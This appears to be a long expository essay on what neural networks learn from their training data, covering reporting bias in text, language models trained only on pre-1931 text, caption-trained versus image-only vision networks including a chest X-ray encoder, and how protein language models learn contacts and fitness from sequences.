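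The network also can't correct the figure from these mentions alone. A world where 29% of bananas are yellow and writers mention a banana's colour 2.8% of the time, whatever the colour, would produce the same 8 and 20 mentions. The two worlds differ only in the colours that writers leave out. A reader who knew the original mention rates could infer that 81% of the bananas with no stated colour are yellow. A network would have to get those rates from somewhere else, perhaps from general statements such as "ripe bananas are yellow", which describe the kind rather than count examples.

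Language models can learn the distortions in text. Paik and colleagues asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with text and with language models (*The World of an Octopus*, 2021). The models' colour distributions correlated more strongly with the inaccurate distributions in text than with people's answers. Models also trained on images matched people's answers more closely.

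### Wrong frequencies and shared errors

How often people write about a disease may have little to do with how common it is, because they write about diseases they are researching, fear or are raising money to cure. *Cross-Care*, a benchmark from 2024, counts how often diseases appear near words for demographic groups in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. It compares these counts and language models' rankings with actual rates in the United States. The models departed substantially from the actual rates, and tuning them towards human preferences did little to remove inconsistencies between languages.

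Text also distorts the world when many writers share a false belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested for this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. They call a false answer *imitative* when a model gives it because it is likely in the training text. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models did better on similar trivia questions that didn't involve a popular misconception. This suggests that the larger models had learned the writers' errors more thoroughly.

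TruthfulQA is now of limited use for ranking models. Its questions have been public for five years, so a model may have trained on them. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a 2025 blog post, showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without seeing the question. The original result on scale also came from models trained only to continue text. Developers now train models further on people's judgements of their answers, which are in effect a second data source. A good score today therefore doesn't show that more web text prevents imitative falsehoods.

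### What the senses add

Some knowledge may be hard to put into words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 words on scales such as how pleasant a word is, how much it involves smell, and how much it involves the hands. The models' ratings were closest to people's on scales unrelated to the senses, less close on sensory scales, and furthest away on scales about movement. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision.

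This test used ratings that the models wrote out, whereas Singh and Chopra looked at internal representations. A model could represent tastes fairly well internally without this having much effect on its ratings. Still, the pattern in the ratings is what we would expect from reporting bias, since people seldom write down things their readers rarely need to be told, such as which muscles they use to open a jar.

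### Models that stop at a date

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year, which shows directly how a change in the writers affects a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest, talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports some of its answers. Its answer about 2026 described a Europe of a billion people and steamships that take ten days between London and New York. Its answer about a second world war was that none was coming because nations had had enough of fighting, but the answer also named China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints.

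By 1930 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so the ten-day steamship probably comes from older books in the collection. A model trained on everything written before a date doesn't necessarily answer like a well-informed person living at that date.

The models don't know later science mostly because it is missing from their training text. The model card for *GPT-1905* describes a smaller model trained on material about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but none about special relativity or the photon. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theoretical computer. Their closest result so far is in programming. After seeing examples of Python, talkie, which was trained on text from before digital computers, completed some one-line programs, including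 a decoder that it produced by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the matching encoder.

Researchers measure the effect of a cut-off more systematically by calculating the probability a model assigns to descriptions of dated events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Their model, TypewriterLM, and other historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-offs, while a modern Llama model's probabilities stayed roughly level. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which tests a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off on annals compiled later, found a similar drop in other models of old text, even one whose training collection included the annals. Some of the drop may therefore come from changes in the writing.

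Another measure is whether the models can explain events, though a weak model fails this test for events on either side of its cut-off. The best version of TypewriterLM gave a correct year and explanation for 6.2% of events before its cut-off, and talkie did so for 34.5%. Both scored 0.1% or less on later events. TypewriterLM did produce an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a periodical that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue. The later events that leaked into talkie include Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany.

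Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin scored higher on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. This is close to a controlled comparison of two groups of writers, but it has one serious flaw because machines had to transcribe the old pages from scans. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

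Style accounts for some of the gap too, because a model can seem to lack knowledge of the world when it is unfamiliar with how people write about it. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing and rewrote them in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%.

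### Is text enough?

Researchers disagree about what this implies, partly because they are arguing about different claims. In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller made the most radical claim, that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of text alone. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. To illustrate, they imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never connected words with sticks or bears.

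Maps inside language models do little to settle this. Researchers fit the probe using true coordinates, so they supply the link between the network's arrangement of places and the Earth. An octopus could have a perfectly proportioned map without knowing where any of the places were. The bear example is different because it predicts a practical failure, which depends on how much text there is. Two islanders may never have discussed bears, but people on the web have discussed them at length, and today's models can give advice about them.

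In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a claim that is easier to test. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, language alone cannot produce genuine understanding. The paper also cites an opposing view from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested in 2023 that text might make other kinds of data redundant. This assumes that whatever matters to people in the world shows up in what they write. A related argument holds that predicting text well requires a model of the world that produced it.

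The evidence supports a weaker version of that last argument. A network trained on text can learn where Mozambique is and how materials behave, but it picks up spelling habits and misconceptions in the same way. Barenholtz's results show that fairly simple word associations capture much of the coarse information. Large models may learn more than these associations, since Llama 2 was better at ordering places within countries, and Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track location and date and report that intervening on them affects the model's predictions.

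The best evidence for LeCun's side is the weak match with perceived colour and the poor ratings for movement. Both results suggest that models extract little of this information from text, but they don't show that text lacks it, and larger models may extract more.

Scale helps when text contains the information but spreads it thinly, as with places in New York. It can't help when the text itself has the wrong proportions, as with the colour of bananas, unless other passages reveal how writers choose what to mention. Koepke and colleagues find that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close the gap with image models on fine detail. Adding images improved the colours models gave for objects in Paik and colleagues' study and the visual ratings in Xu and colleagues', both cases where photographs record what writers leave out. No collection of photographs, however, would correct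 a network's estimate of how common a disease is.

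## What changes when images are learned with or without human descriptions?

Most photographs on the web appear near words that somebody wrote about them. Engineers can train an image network on both the pictures and the words, or on the pictures alone. Comparing the two networks shows which distinctions the descriptions help a network learn and which they don't.

### Matching images to captions

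Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original) and compares every image with every caption. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, multiplied by an adjustable constant, the loss for image i is

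−log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ]

This loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. Swapping the roles of image and caption in the formula gives a loss for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues first tried predicting captions word by word, but matching whole captions was roughly 12 times as efficient.

With large batches, the best possible s_ij is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of p(image, caption) / (p(image) × p(caption)). This is pointwise mutual information again, now between pictures and captions rather than words. So, as in next-word prediction, the network can represent two pictures identically without raising the loss if each caption is as likely for one as for the other. If people write "my dog asleep on the sofa" whichever way the dog is facing, telling left from right would not lower the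 loss. The network might still encode the direction, since the loss doesn't penalise doing so.

### Learning from images alone

DINO, the method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) describe in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses no text or labels. It trains one network, the student, to match the output of another with the same architecture, the teacher. A program cuts two large crops and several small ones from each picture and randomly alters their colours and sharpness. The teacher receives only the large crops, while the student receives all of them. Each network outputs probabilities over a set of categories that have no names. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities P_s for one crop match the teacher's probabilities P_t for a different crop of the same picture, by minimising

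−Σ_k P_t(k) log P_s(k)

Given a crop of a dog's ear, for example, the student has to predict the teacher's output for most of the dog. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The two networks' outputs could match simply because both networks gave the same output for every picture. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which stops one category from dominating. It also sharpens the result, which stops all categories from becoming equally likely. A later version, DINOv2, also hides patches of the picture from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's representations of them.

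This training also has blind spots chosen by people. For instance, the student must match the teacher despite random changes in colour, which discourages the network from relying on exact colours.

Caron and colleagues found that the attention of DINO, a network trained without labels, traces the outlines of objects. Attention is the weight the network gives to different parts of a picture. The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap with the true outlines of 45.9 out of 100 for DINO and 27.3 for a network trained on the same pictures with labels. An ImageNet label gives one category for the whole picture, so learning to predict it does little to teach a network where the object's edges are.

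### Two billion shared images

Comparisons between CLIP and DINO used to be hard to interpret because the two trained on different images. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network on the same two billion web images from the MetaCLIP collection. The CLIP networks also received the captions, while the others trained on the images alone with DINOv2's method. The networks had between one and seven billion weights.

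Fan and colleagues tested each image network by freezing it, connecting it to the same language model and training the combination to answer questions about pictures. They used 16 benchmarks in four groups. The table gives average scores after each network had seen two billion images.

| Type of question | Images only, 1 billion weights | CLIP, 1 billion weights | Images only, 7 billion weights | CLIP, 7 billion weights |
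|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
| Knowledge | 46.1 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Vision-centred, such as depth and counting | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 55.4 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |

At the smallest size, CLIP scored higher overall than the image-only network because it was much better at reading text and charts. Image-only networks improved steadily with size and overtook CLIP on average at five billion weights, while CLIP hardly improved. The largest image-only network was clearly better than CLIP on vision-centred questions, which depend on details that captions seldom mention.

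This comparison changed both the captions and the training task, so not every difference comes from the captions. Fan and colleagues also trained networks without captions to fill in hidden parts of the same pictures. These networks did better than the DINO-style networks, which also used no captions, on text and charts but worse on the other groups.

Human language also influenced the image-only networks, because researchers had used text to select their training pictures. To build CLIP's original dataset, Radford and colleagues searched for images whose text contained at least one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and the researchers capped the number of images per query so that common words would not dominate. MetaCLIP follows the same procedure, so it also excludes pictures whose text contains none of the queries.

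Fan and colleagues used a vision-language model to find the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents. They then trained a two-billion-weight network on only those images, without captions, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, above the 36.1 of a CLIP network trained on the full collection with captions. So CLIP's advantage in reading did not depend on captions, because a network can learn to read from images alone if it sees enough that contain writing.

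### Details within a picture

Image-only training has its largest advantage in tasks that need a separate answer for each part of a picture, such as segmentation, which means labelling every pixel as road, tree, person and so on. When tested with simple probes on a segmentation benchmark, Fan and colleagues' smallest image-only network scored 46.6, while an existing caption-trained MetaCLIP network scored 38.0.

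*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap. It compares a network of nearly seven billion weights, trained mainly on pictures from public Instagram posts, with two leading caption-trained networks, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Under the paper's own test settings, DINOv3 scored 55.9 on the same segmentation benchmark, against 42.7 for SigLIP 2 and 38.9 for Perception Encoder. In matching points on an object across different views, DINOv3 got 64.4% right, against 49.4% and 39.9%. The three scored about the same on ordinary classification. The networks also differed in size and training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about captions than Fan and colleagues' experiment.

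Networks can also lose local detail when they learn without captions. Siméoni and colleagues found that during long image-only training, classification kept improving while segmentation got worse. They fixed this by keeping the similarities between image patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network. Fan and colleagues' largest image-only network had the same problem. As its training grew from two to eight billion images, it got better at reading text in images, but its segmentation score fell from 49.1 to 42.1.

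### X-rays without the reports

Medical images are a clearer case of missing descriptions, because radiologists write reports for a particular purpose. Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* that reports on healthy chest X-rays often contain only the phrase "No cardiopulmonary process". Two healthy people may have differently shaped hearts, ribs and lungs, but training a network to match their X-rays to the same phrase encourages it to treat the images alike.

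Pérez-García and colleagues trained RAD-DINO on 838,000 chest X-rays without reports, starting from a DINOv2 network already trained on ordinary pictures. They then selected X-rays whose reports noted no findings and linked them to patients' medical records. They used simple probes to predict each patient's sex and which of five bands the patient's age, weight and body mass index each fell into. They ran the same test on BiomedCLIP and BioViL-T, two networks trained on medical images with text.

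| Property predicted | RAD-DINO | BiomedCLIP | BioViL-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.6% | 86.0% | 75.1% |
| Age | 72.3% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Weight | 62.4% | 52.8% | 43.8% |
| Body mass index | 71.3% | 54.2% | 47.6% |

Reports don't routinely mention these properties. The networks trained with text retained some information about them, so leaving a property out of the text weakens its representation but doesn't erase it. The networks also differed in architecture, training images and resolution, though Pérez-García and colleagues expect the last two to matter less for large-scale features of the body like these.

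The results for each disease reflect how well radiologists' reports cover it. RAD-DINO did best on five of seven findings in one test, with its biggest leads on tuberculosis and pulmonary fibrosis, which each appear in fewer than 1% of the reports in the main public collection. Networks trained with reports did better on enlarged hearts and enlarged aortas, which are large structures with clear borders that reports describe well. Part of RAD-DINO's overall advantage came from training on more images. It only matched its closest rival, MRM, which learned from reports as well as images, when the two trained on about the same number of images.

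In another test, the researchers connected each image network to a language model and trained the combination to write reports. One network was a version of RAD-DINO trained on the same 197,000 X-rays as BioViL-T, but without the reports that BioViL-T also learned from. This version scored 31.5 for the accuracy of the reported findings, higher than BioViL-T's 28.4 and close to the full RAD-DINO's 31.9.

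### Which networks judge similarity as people do?

Segmentation and medical tests show what information a network has, but people's similarity judgements show which distinctions matter to people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks with people using 1.46 million answers to an odd-one-out task. Each person saw pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the others. A network's choice was the picture left over after pairing the two with the closest embeddings. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and the highest achievable score is about 67% because people disagree among themselves.

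Changing the training objective noticeably changed a network's score, while changing the architecture had little effect and adding weights made no consistent difference. Training data mattered too. After a linear adjustment fitted to human answers, the networks trained on captioned images reached 60 to 61.5%, ahead of those trained on ImageNet, a smaller collection of labelled photographs. But a network trained on about three billion labelled images, with no captions, scored equally well. Muttenthaler and colleagues' image-only networks had all trained on ImageNet, so the study doesn't show whether they fell behind because they lacked descriptions or because they had less varied pictures.

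The task itself favours categories that have names. Its objects came from 1,854 concrete English nouns, and each question used three chosen at random. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that people's choices in such a task mostly reflect broad categories, such as animals versus tools, and reveal little about finer features. A network could represent the shape of a dog's ear in great detail without doing any better on the task.

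Later work on behaviour and the brain mostly agrees that architecture is not the main factor. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* cites studies in which data and objective often mattered more, including a large 2024 comparison of image networks with the brain by Conwell and colleagues. In its own analysis of 162 networks, those that shared more dimensions with other networks were better at predicting people's similarity judgements and activity in the part of the macaque brain that recognises objects, but no single choice of data, objective or architecture explained which networks these were. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found a similar pattern in human brain scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

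The training objective did matter in one well-controlled part of the 162-network analysis, which compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. Those trained to classify objects and scenes had the largest number of widely shared dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from pictures had the fewest. Across all 162 networks, the widely shared dimensions mostly corresponded to concepts such as animals or food, while many of the others made no sense to human raters. Training on tasks based on human categories therefore seems to make networks more likely to learn concepts that people recognise.

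### The case for descriptions

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* finds that even very broad human categories can have this effect. Because people have already written captions, they provide such categories, along with many finer ones, with little extra effort. Earlier large-scale systems trained on fixed lists of 1,000 or 18,291 categories, whereas a caption can mention anything that has a name.

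Captions also let CLIP recognise a category from its name alone. A user gives it the names of the possible categories, and CLIP picks the name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 had trained on. An image-only network may group pictures of dogs together, but it cannot connect the group with the word "dog".

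Captions help small networks learn more from the same pictures, as they did for the one-billion-weight CLIP in Fan and colleagues' test. They may also let a smaller network match a larger one. SigLIP, a caption-trained network with about 400 million weights, averaged 55.4 on the same questions, while Fan and colleagues' best image-only network at the same resolution averaged 55.2 with seven billion weights. However, SigLIP had seen more than five times as many images.

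Engineers can also add language after the image network has finished learning, as Fan and colleagues did for their tests and Pérez-García and colleagues did to generate X-ray reports. Both groups froze the image network while training the language model, so the language model could learn the words people use without the image network losing visual distinctions that people rarely write down.

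## What does a network learn from the sequences of natural proteins?

A *protein language model* trains on amino acid sequences much as a text model trains on sentences, without accompanying descriptions of the proteins. Whatever it learns about proteins therefore comes from statistical patterns in the sequences. Evolution produced the order of the amino acids, and laboratories' choices of which organisms to sequence affected which proteins are in the data.

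### Predicting hidden amino acids

Many studies of protein language models use Meta's ESM-2 family, which ranges from 8 million to 15 billion weights. During training, a program hides about 15% of the amino acids in a sequence, and the model gives a probability to each of the 20 possibilities at each hidden position. As in next-word prediction, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Raising e to the power of this loss gives the *perplexity*, which is 1 for a model that is always certain and right, and 20 for one that gives every amino acid the same probability. Other models, such as ProGen3, can predict the next amino acid instead. Neither task requires anyone to label a protein's shape, function or species.

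Three processes determine which sequences end up in a database. Mutations arise at random, and natural selection removes many of those that damage the protein. Descendants inherit amino acids from a shared ancestor, including some that other amino acids could replace without harm. People also choose what to sequence, and Arcadia Science (2024) points out that public protein databases grew without an overall plan for covering the diversity of life. The training loss depends only on the sequences these processes produce together, so it gives a model no direct signal for telling a useful amino acid from one that is merely inherited or oversampled.

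Training on proteins also changes how a network computes. Hart, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language*, compared four architectures, each trained once on text and once on proteins. They measured how strongly attention depends on a token's position versus its identity and context. In three of the four architectures, this balance varied more between inputs in the protein version. However, the protein versions also had a much smaller vocabulary, with little more than 20 tokens instead of tens of thousands.

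### How coevolution reveals contacts

Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that makes the negative one positive would push them apart. A second mutation that makes the originally positive one negative would restore the attraction. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which biologists call *coevolution*.

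To detect it, researchers line up related proteins position by position in a *multiple sequence alignment*. In an invented set of 100 relatives, each of the two positions is positively charged in half the sequences and negatively charged in the rest. If the positions varied independently, about 50 sequences would have opposite charges at the two positions. If 90 do, the positions may well touch. This is the same comparison of P_ij with P_i P_j that produced the circle of months from word counts, except that here i and j are amino acids at particular positions.

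Correlation alone is not enough, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C can be correlated without touching. A *Potts model* deals with this by fitting all the pairs at once:

P(x) ∝ exp[ Σ_i h_i(x_i) + Σ_{i<j} e_ij(x_i, x_j) ]

Here h_i describes the preference for each amino acid at position i, and the coupling e_ij describes the preference for each combination at positions i and j. The fitted model reproduces the observed frequencies of single amino acids and of pairs. The pairs of positions with the strongest couplings are the predicted contacts. A simpler method, which inverts the correlation matrix, works in much the same way.

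Shared ancestry is harder to remove. If one ancestor acquired two harmless mutations, all its descendants may carry both, and the positions will look as though they coevolved. To test how much this matters, Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, generated artificial sequences from Potts models, with and without an evolutionary tree. They compared a Potts model with MSA Transformer, a network that takes in a whole multiple sequence alignment. Adding the tree reduced the accuracy of contact prediction two to three times as much for the Potts model as for the network. The Potts model did better on the sequences without a tree, but those sequences were themselves generated from a Potts model. Training on many families seems to help a network at least partly separate contacts from ancestry.

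### Physics, families or fragments?

Researchers can extract accurate contacts from ESM-2 even though it takes in only a single sequence, with no related sequences to compare. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) tested three explanations for this in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding. It might store a coevolution pattern for each protein family and look up the right one. Or it might store smaller patterns for pairs of interacting fragments, which different families can share.

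ESM-2 predicts a protein's structure better when the training data contains a larger number of similar sequences. This is evidence against the idea that the network learned the physics of folding, because the laws of folding don't depend on how many relatives a protein has.

Zhang and colleagues also tested networks on isoforms, which are variants of a protein that a cell makes by cutting and joining the RNA copy of a gene in different ways. They chose 18 isoforms that lack part of a folded region and so probably stay unfolded or take another shape. But ESMFold and OmegaFold, two networks based on protein language models, generally predicted that the remaining part would keep its shape from the full protein. So did AlphaFold2, which also learned from solved structures. One isoform of myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein, lacks two helices. All three networks placed the rest within about 1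 ångström, on average, of its position in the complete protein, which left water-repelling amino acids exposed where the helices would have covered them. These predictions are implausible, but they have not been proven wrong because nobody has measured the isoforms' real shapes.

To find out what ESM-2 stores, Zhang and colleagues developed the *categorical Jacobian*. They change one amino acid in the input to each of the 20 possibilities in turn and record how the model's output changes at every position:

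J(i, a, j, b) = f_jb(x with amino acid a at position i) − f_jb(x)

where f_jb is the model's score for amino acid b at position j. A large effect of position i on position j suggests a contact. Applied to a Potts model, the same procedure returns its couplings, so the researchers could compare the two directly.

They used 1,431 proteins of known structure and considered only pairs of amino acids more than 24 positions apart. For each protein, they took a number of top-scoring pairs equal to half its length in amino acids and counted how many were real contacts. For a protein as long as green fluorescent protein, which has 238 amino acids, that would be 119 pairs.

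| Method | What it learned from | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Related sequences from one family | 0.67 |
| Categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 | Unlabelled sequences from many families | 0.80 |
| Supervised contact head on ESM-2 | The same sequences, plus known contacts | 0.87 |

The Jacobian result best measures what ESM-2 learned from sequences alone, since the contact head also used solved structures. The couplings became more like the linear model's as ESM-2 grew, up to about 150 million weights. However, every protein tested had more than 1,000 known relatives, so the scores cover only well-documented families.

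The final experiment tested whether ESM-2 needs to recognise the whole protein to predict contacts. Zhang and colleagues hid everything except two interacting segments of 11 amino acids each, then gradually revealed more. If the model had to identify the family, amino acids from anywhere in the protein should have helped about equally. Instead, revealing the neighbours of the two segments was about 2.5 to 3 times as effective as revealing random positions. For segments close together in the chain, the model recovered half the contacts once about 16 neighbours were visible on each side.

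The predicted contacts often returned suddenly as more neighbours became visible. In SusD, a bacterial protein that binds starch, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when 13 neighbours were visible on each side, but predicted the complete contact when 14 were visible. This supports the fragment hypothesis, though a long enough fragment might also identify the protein's family.

Limited storage is another reason to expect a network to learn fragments. Storing a value for every pair of amino acids at every two positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion numbers. Keeping only the likely contacts would reduce this to about 4 billion, close to the number of parameters at which ESM-2 stops improving much. Sharing fragments between families would reduce it further.

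### Renaming the amino acids

Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, question whether accurate contact predictions show that a model uses coevolution. They renamed the amino acids consistently throughout a protein family, so that every alanine might become a tryptophan, for example. Renaming doesn't change the correlations between positions, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences finds the same contacts. They then measured what share of its original contacts each network still predicted.

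| Model | All 20 letters renamed at random | Letters renamed within groups of similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million weights | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million weights | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Inverse-correlation method | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Model size made no difference to the collapse, which was just as severe in an ESM-2 model with 3 billion weights. The number of changed letters didn't cause it either. In the protein cytochrome c, renaming letters within groups of similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 69.9% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved only 1.3%.

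Batra and Keluskar conclude that the networks match patterns of particular amino acids instead of extracting correlations directly. This rules out a general procedure that would work on any 20 symbols, but it doesn't show that the patterns came from something other than coevolution. The Potts model was refitted after the renaming, while the networks kept the weights they had learned from the original letters. A look-up of stored fragments, as Zhang and colleagues propose, should fail in the same way. A network trained from scratch on renamed sequences would presumably learn the same patterns under the new names.

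The results for similar amino acids are more informative about concepts. The input letters are arbitrary symbols, so a network can learn that isoleucine resembles valine more than lysine only from how the letters are used. Larger ESM-2 models tolerated swaps within groups of similar amino acids better, which suggests they had learned the groups more thoroughly. This tolerance varied between proteins. After renaming within groups, ESM-2 kept 67.5% of its contacts in ubiquitin but only 7.1% in a part of protein G.

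### Common and rare branches of life

Researchers often use a protein language model to score a mutation by comparing the probabilities of the new and old amino acids:

score = ln p(new) − ln p(old)

A strongly negative score is supposed to mean the mutation is harmful. Suppose two amino acids work equally well at some position, but 90% of the sequences in the database carry the first because they come from heavily studied species. A model that matches these frequencies scores a change from the first to the second at ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and the reverse change at ln(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2. Both scores should be zero. As with the colours of bananas, more data in the same proportions would not correct the error.

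Ding and Steinhardt (2024), in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*, found that these models systematically give higher probabilities to proteins from some species, whatever the protein, largely because databases contain more sequences from some species than others. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species accounted for 26 to 69% of the variation in probability, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein. Designing proteins by maximising this probability may therefore remove useful adaptations from the proteins of organisms that live in extreme conditions.

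Viruses are an extreme case of underrepresentation. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) counted 46.3 million groups of similar sequences from cellular organisms in UniRef50, the collection used to train ESM-2, and only about 390,000 from viruses. They then averaged each protein's representations into one embedding and looked for the direction along which the embeddings varied most. In the 600-million-weight version of ESMC, a newer relative of ESM-2, this direction accounted for 73% of the variation. Cellular proteins came first along it, followed by viral proteins and then shuffled and random sequences, and this order almost perfectly matched the order of their perplexities.

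Bigot and colleagues call this direction *nativeness*, meaning how well a sequence fits the patterns the model learned. Those patterns come from the training database, so nativeness would change if the database did. A protein from an influenza virus can be less native than a bacterial protein and still function just as well.

Lack of exposure may not be the whole explanation. The researchers tested 1,723 cellular proteins that were added to databases after the model's release. The model's median perplexity on these was 5.3, compared with 3.2 on older cellular proteins and 15.3 on viral ones. It had never trained on the new proteins but had probably trained on their relatives, so the test is stronger evidence against simple memorisation than against an effect of sampling.

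Larger models predicted the proteins of some viruses much better, but not others. As models grew from 300 million to 6 billion weights, the share of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5% to 17%. Predictions improved the most for retroviruses and papillomaviruses, and hardly at all for the influenza family. Retroviral proteins are easier to predict because many of them resemble proteins encoded in cellular genomes, which the training data covers well.

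### Why sequences alone don't determine fitness

Balancing the species would not solve the whole problem, because ancestry would still affect the frequencies. Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, show that this difficulty remains even with unlimited data. In standard models of evolution, a lineage that evolves for long enough has sequence x with probability

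p_∞(x) = exp(β f(x)) / Z

where f(x) is the logarithm of fitness, β is a positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If databases contained independent samples from p_∞, the logarithm of a sequence's frequency would reveal its fitness, up to a scale and a constant. But real lineages share ancestors and haven't evolved separately for long enough to erase the resemblance. The distribution of sequences in the database, p_0, can therefore differ from p_∞.

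Weinstein and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to detect ancestry from the correlations between sequences and subtract it. They assume only that the order in which the sequences are listed carries no information. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, an infinite series of such sequences is indistinguishable from independent draws from some p_0. A fitness function equal to ln p_0(x) / β would produce the same draws with no effect of ancestry. A group of similar sequences may therefore reflect high fitness or a recent common ancestor, and we cannot tell which from the sequences alone.

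The proof allows fitness to be any function of the sequence. Researchers can make progress by assuming something about the function's form, and this can favour a model that fits the data less well. Suppose two harmless mutations occurred one after the other, so that no known sequence has the second without the first. A model that reproduces the database perfectly would treat the missing combination as nearly impossible, while one that treats each position separately would correctly allow it. Weinstein and colleagues tested existing models on more than 100 datasets and found that the models systematically predicted fitness better than the estimated distribution of the data did.

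Later corrections also add assumptions. In *From Likelihood to Fitness*, Pugh and colleagues (2025) average a model's scores for a mutation over related sequences that face similar selection. This reduces the influence of any one sequence's history and requires no retraining. *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference* finds that further training on unlabelled sequences helps with proteins that a model gives unusually low probability. The proof still applies to both methods, but they can improve predictions if related proteins have similar requirements.

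### Do larger models predict mutations better?

Larger protein language models predict hidden amino acids better, but they are not reliably better at predicting the effects of mutations. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM-2 models with 650 million and 3 billion weights outperform the one with 15 billion. ProGen3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights outperform those with 10 and 46 billion. A blog post by arogozhnikov (2026), summarising an analysis by Pascal Notin, similarly reports that performance levels off after about 1 billion weights and declines after 5 billion. Models that combine related sequences with three-dimensional structures rank highest.

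Hou and colleagues analysed 154 laboratory experiments that measured the effects of many mutations. Models predicted these effects best when they gave the natural amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. A model that gave much lower probabilities had learned little about the protein, while one that gave probabilities near 1 scored almost every mutation as harmful and could no longer rank them.

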